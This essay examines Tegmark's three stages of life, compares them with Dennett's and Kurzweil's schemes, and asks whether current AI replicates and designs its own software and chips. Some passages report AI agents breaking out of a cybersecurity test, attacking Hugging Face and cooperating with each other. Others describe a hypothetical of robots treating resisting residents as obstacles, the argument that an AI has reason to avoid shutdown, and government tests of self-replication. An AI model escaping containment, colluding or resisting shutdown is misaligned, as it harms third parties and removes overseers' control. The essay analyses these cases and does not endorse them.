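In New Left Review, Impett objects that Tegmark has borrowed the distinction between hardware and software from computers. He traces the idea of life as information processing back to the cybernetics of the late 1940s, which grew out of wartime research on radar and weapons control. He argues that modern computers keep hardware and software completely separate, and that Tegmark's stages rely on that separation.

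Brains don't have separate hardware and software. When Tegmark learned English, the connections between his neurons changed, so installing the software altered the hardware. Even Stentor, a single-celled organism, learns by modifying its proteins.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has suggested building machines that work this way too. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), he points out that it takes a lot of energy to make digital chips behave identically, so that any of them can run the same program. If chips didn't have to be identical, each could learn to use its own quirks and might need far less power. But what it learned would be of no use to a slightly different chip and would be lost when the chip failed. Hinton calls this "mortal computation". One such machine could pass on its knowledge only by training another.

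Tegmark's stages depend on a difference between what a creature can change about itself by learning and what it can't, so they don't require a strict split between hardware and software. That difference is real even though both kinds of change are physical. Tegmark could rewire some of his synapses by studying English, but no amount of study would have given him a brain a thousand times bigger.

The comparison with software is more misleading about copying. A person can't transfer English to a child as a file, so the child has to learn it from the beginning. Life 3.0 could have the same limitation if it ran on Hinton's mortal hardware. It might design superb bodies for its descendants, but it would still have to teach them what it had learned.

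### One ladder or several?

Other writers have divided up the same history more finely. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), sorts creatures by how they arrive at good behaviour:

- Darwinian creatures inherit their behaviour, and natural selection removes the ones whose behaviour fails.
- Skinnerian creatures try out different actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards.
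- Popperian creatures test actions in their heads first, so a bad idea can fail without killing them.
- Gregorian creatures also think with tools they get from their culture, above all words.

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) covers more time, with six epochs that run from the beginning of physics and chemistry to a universe full of intelligence. The three schemes line up roughly like this:

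| Tegmark | Dennett | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| (before life) | | 1. Physics and chemistry |
| Life 1.0 | Darwinian | 2. Biology and DNA |
| between 1.0 and 2.0 | Skinnerian, Popperian | 3. Brains |
| Life 2.0 | Gregorian | 4. Technology |
| Life 3.0 | | 5. Merger of human technology and human intelligence; 6. The universe wakes up |

Tegmark's three stages leave out most of what is interesting about animals, as his own example of the peanut allergy shows. A purely Skinnerian girl would have to eat peanuts and fall ill before she learned to avoid them, while a Gregorian girl can learn this from her doctor. Tegmark counts both as learning, although only the second lets people learn from harm that happened to others.

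Unlike Dennett's scheme, Tegmark's takes into account whether a creature can redesign its own body. A Gregorian creature that could rebuild its own brain would still be Gregorian. Kurzweil's sequence does cover that change, but it also includes his prediction that humans and machines will merge. Tegmark's Life 3.0 could be a redesigned human, a machine or a mixture of the two.

Keating takes the decimals that Tegmark uses for intermediate cases to imply a continuous scale, and mocks them by asking whether Life 3.1 differs from Life 3.1415. But the extra tenth stands for learning in mice and surgery in humans, so two separate scores would work better, one for how far a creature can change its software and one for how far it can change its hardware. A mouse would score a little for software and nothing for hardware. A surgeon with a pacemaker would score highly for software and a little for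 hardware. The insulin-producing bacterium would score nothing for its new genes, because people designed them.

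## How has Tegmark restated the scheme, and does today's AI fit it?

Tegmark has kept the three stages since 2017, but he now also describes advanced AI as a new species. His politics have changed more, from asking people in 2017 what future they wanted to calling, since 2025, for a prohibition on superintelligence. AI has come much closer to parts of his definition of Life 3.0. As of December 2026, it writes much of its own software and helps design chips, but it still isn't Life 3.0, because people build and maintain the machines it runs on.

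### The stages in interviews, 2017 to 2023

While promoting the book, Tegmark said that Life 3.0 didn't exist yet. He told Ask A Biologist that humans might be Life 2.1, and then talked mostly about what people should want from AI. He said he asks students who want career advice where they hope to be in the future, and that a student who could only answer that she might get cancer or be murdered would be planning badly. He thought society was making the same mistake by picturing the future through dystopian films.

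Tegmark returned to the stages on the Lex Fridman Podcast in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. He may have moved the line between Life 1.0 and Life 2.0. According to Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark*, a machine-written summary of the interview, Life 2.0 includes animals with brains that can learn during their lifetimes. Summify's *Max Tegmark*, another machine-written summary, mentions only humans, so the inclusion of animals may have been loose wording and not a deliberate revision.

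Including other animals in Life 2.0 would move mice up from Life 1.1 and give chimpanzees that learn to open a puzzle box an obvious place. But "cultural stage" would then be a poor name for Life 2.0, since most animals with brains pass on little of what they learn. The stage would also have begun hundreds of millions of years ago, rather than about 100,000.

Both summaries describe Life 3.0 as AI that can change its own hardware and software. In the book, humans can also reach Life 3.0 by redesigning themselves. That idea had not disappeared by 2023, since Summify mentions brain implants as a possible Life 2.2.

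### A new species

According to Video Highlight, Tegmark also told Fridman that humans are in effect building a new species. Nonzero's *How to Not Lose Control of AI* (2025), a podcast conversation with the writer Robert Wright, has a chapter called "AI as a species not a technology". Tegmark explained the idea to the physicist Brian Keating in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), a Ukrainian report on that interview, he defined a species as something that can keep its complexity and copy itself. He said that AI can of course copy itself, and that robots more capable than people could clear land, build factories and manufacture more robots.

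This is almost exactly the book's definition of life, and it doesn't work as a definition of species. To biologists, a species is a group of related organisms, but a single bacterium can retain its complexity and replicate, so by Tegmark's wording every bacterium would be a species. It is also unclear which AIs would belong to the same species. A million running copies of one model are more alike than identical twins, while models from rival companies don't share a common ancestor as two breeds of dog do.

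The newer definition leaves out self-design, the ability that separates the three stages. The word "species" adds the idea of a rival. Tegmark asks whether humans would still be in charge of Earth and, if not, why they should agree to that. He again compares humans to ants in the way of a building project, and contrasts the ants with horses, which people keep because they are useful or well liked. In one of his examples, robots decide to cover California with data centres and want to demolish people's houses. If the residents resisted, the robots might treat them as an obstacle and justify their response as self-defence.

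For this to happen, the robots would need to control land and industry and have goals that conflict with ours, but they wouldn't need to be a species, just as an invading army doesn't.

The word "species" could even mislead people about how AI would behave. Tegmark told Fridman that AI could be more alien than any animal, because it doesn't come from Darwinian competition and so needn't fear death or care about its own survival. Someone who hears "species" will probably expect AI to do both. Tegmark could reply that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, since it can't achieve the goal once it's switched off. That's a good argument, but it would apply just as well to a machine that had never copied itself.

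### Rogue AI or human error?

Tegmark also drew on a real incident from July 2026. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tegmark told Keating that the agents (AI systems that act on their own) had found each other in chats, cooperated, suspected each other of cheating and come into conflict.

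The computer scientist Oren Etzioni debated the incident with Tegmark that autumn. Etzioni (2026) recounts in *Etzioni on AI* that they disagreed about whether the AI had gone rogue or people had made a mistake. But neither trusted companies to regulate themselves, and both wanted to limit each system's access to what its task requires. The legal scholar Klonick (2026) had already argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the real lesson wasn't that AI had gone rogue. She was more worried that self-serving hype would steer regulators towards the wrong fixes. Tegmark discussed the subject again in November on another podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control*.

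Engineers can build a weak enclosure and an AI can still be what finds the hole, so the two explanations are compatible. Their relative weight matters for deciding who is liable and what to fix, but much less for deciding whether the agents were a new form of life. Tegmark's definition doesn't include cooperation or suspicion, and the agents depended on computers that people had built and were paying for.

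### From steering AI to prohibiting superintelligence

In 2017, Tegmark told PRI, a US public radio network, "I don't think we should try to stop technology. I think it's impossible." He wanted people's wisdom in managing technology to stay ahead of its power. By March 2023 he was helping to lead the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

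Tegmark told Fridman that his reasons were that AI had advanced faster than he expected, while safety research and policy had moved more slowly. He thought the heads of the leading companies were idealistic people caught in a race that no company could leave on its own, because shareholders could replace an executive who slowed down. He thought public pressure on all the companies at once might let them pause together, but the leading labs carried on training models.

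The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no six-month limit. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeated the demand and also opposed AI designs that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously. Those abilities are most of what would make an AI Life 3.0, so Tegmark's institute wants to keep AI out of the third stage, at least for now.

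This is less of a reversal than it seems. He was already saying in 2017 that learning from mistakes is a terrible strategy with superhuman AI, because people would probably get only one chance. The 2023 letter also did not apply to most AI research. But he did change his mind about whether a technology can be stopped. As a precedent, he told Fridman that biologists in the 1970s paused some of their own genetic experiments because they couldn't predict the results.

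### Can AI keep itself going and make copies?

In *A New Form Of Life*, the biologist Haseltine (2026) goes further than Tegmark and writes that AI is already alive by any working definition that draws on biology. "Any" is too strong, because NASA's working definition of life is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", and a language model isn't a chemical system. AI is more likely to meet Tegmark's definition because it doesn't depend on what a thing is made of.

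Its first requirement is that a living thing retains its complexity. A stored model file can do this passively for years, but a running system needs constant repair. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on up to 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes about 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Ordinary automation handled nearly all the restarts but couldn't replace broken chips, so the system still relied on technicians.

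Copying the file is easy. A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training, takes up about a terabyte at one byte each. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, the copy takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds ≈ 13 minutes.

A well-fed *E. coli* bacterium takes about twenty minutes to divide, so the AI is slightly faster. But the bacterium also makes the membrane and proteins its copy needs, while the copied model can't run without another set of expensive chips. A virus is a closer comparison, since it carries its own instructions but needs a cell's machinery to reproduce.

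Governments worry that an AI could get a copy of itself running on other people's computers and keep it there without help, which is harder than copying a file. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simplified versions of the steps involved. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models had improved a great deal but were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Models have become much more capable since then, so that judgement may not last. Even an AI that succeeded would only have taken over existing computers. It would not meet Tegmark's fuller definition, which also requires a living thing's information to determine the blueprints for its hardware.

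### Does AI design its own software?

AI comes closest to Life 3.0 here. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, improves computer programs by a kind of artificial evolution:

1. People supply a program and a way to score it automatically.
2. Language models from Google's Gemini family suggest changes to the code.
3. The system runs each new version and scores it.
4. The best versions go into the instructions for the next round of suggestions.

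One of AlphaEvolve's programs, for scheduling work in Google's data centres, recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another made a key calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. Gemini had thus helped to speed up the training of its own successors, which is recursive self-improvement, though on a small scale and with people involved. Fifty successive 1% savings would still leave training taking about 60% as long as before (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). AlphaEvolve's developers called the gains moderate and said that each round of feedback took months.

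AI has since taken over much more of the programming. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. In April 2026 he put the share at 75%, with engineers approving the code. AI now generally writes most of the code at the leading labs. These figures don't show how much of the design AI does, because an engineer who decides what to build and lets a model write every line has still done much of it.

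Language models can also favour their own output when they compare it with other work. This is a serious weakness in a system meant to improve itself, because it has to recognise which of two versions is better. AlphaEvolve avoids this problem by using an automatic score, and a computer can check a mathematical proof, but there is no such score for whether a research question is worth asking. AI is therefore better able to improve software when a machine can check the answer.

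The answer also depends on whether "life" means an individual or a lineage. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so what it learns after that lasts only as long as its working memory or its notes. In that sense, an individual model is worse than a human at installing software. The case for calling AI a self-designing form of life is much stronger for a lineage, because each generation of models helps write the code that trains the next.

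### Does AI design and build its own hardware?

AI already designs parts of chips. Google DeepMind's AlphaChip treats chip layout as a game, placing blocks of circuitry one at a time and receiving a reward for the finished arrangement. Google used it for 25 blocks of Trillium, an AI chip announced in 2024, and reported 6.2% less wiring than in its engineers' layouts. But Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, found that older methods could do as well or better. Google replied that the researchers hadn't first trained the system on other chips, as its method requires.

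AlphaEvolve has made a smaller contribution. It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google planned to remove them from a future AI chip. OpenAI used its own models to help shrink the chip it was designing with the manufacturer Broadcom. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in October 2025 that human experts could have found all the improvements, but would have needed another month to get to some of them because they were so far down their lists.

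Turning a finished design into a chip takes much more work. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Each machine has about 100,000 parts and depends on hundreds of suppliers. People also build the power plants and data centres, even where they use a lot of automation.

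Since 2001, the Japanese company Fanuc has run a factory where robots assemble about fifty other robots a day and can work unsupervised for up to a month. Assembly is one step in the self-reproduction of robots that Tegmark describes. But Fanuc's robots don't mine metal, make advanced chips or design the next model, and an AI would need all of these abilities together to manage without people.

| Part of the definition | What AI can do itself | What AI does with people | What people still do |
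|---|---|---|---|
| Retaining complexity | find and fix many software faults | monitor and manage data centres | replace broken parts, supply power |
| Replicating | copy its files, if it has access | set up new copies on existing computers | build, own and pay for the computers |
| Designing software | improve programs that a computer can score | write most of the labs' code, run experiments | set the aims, judge open-ended research, approve new models |
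| Designing hardware | arrange blocks on a chip, simplify circuits | develop complete chips | make chips, build factories and power plants |

### Gene editing

Humans could also redesign their own hardware by editing genes. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. Unlike a pacemaker, a change to an embryo's genes can pass to later generations. Doctors now use gene editing to treat sickle-cell disease, but they edit only the patient's blood stem cells, so the patient's children don't inherit the change. Both cases involve a very small part of the genome. Traits such as intelligence depend on thousands of genetic differences, most with tiny effects, and nobody knows how to rewrite them to produce a much better brain.
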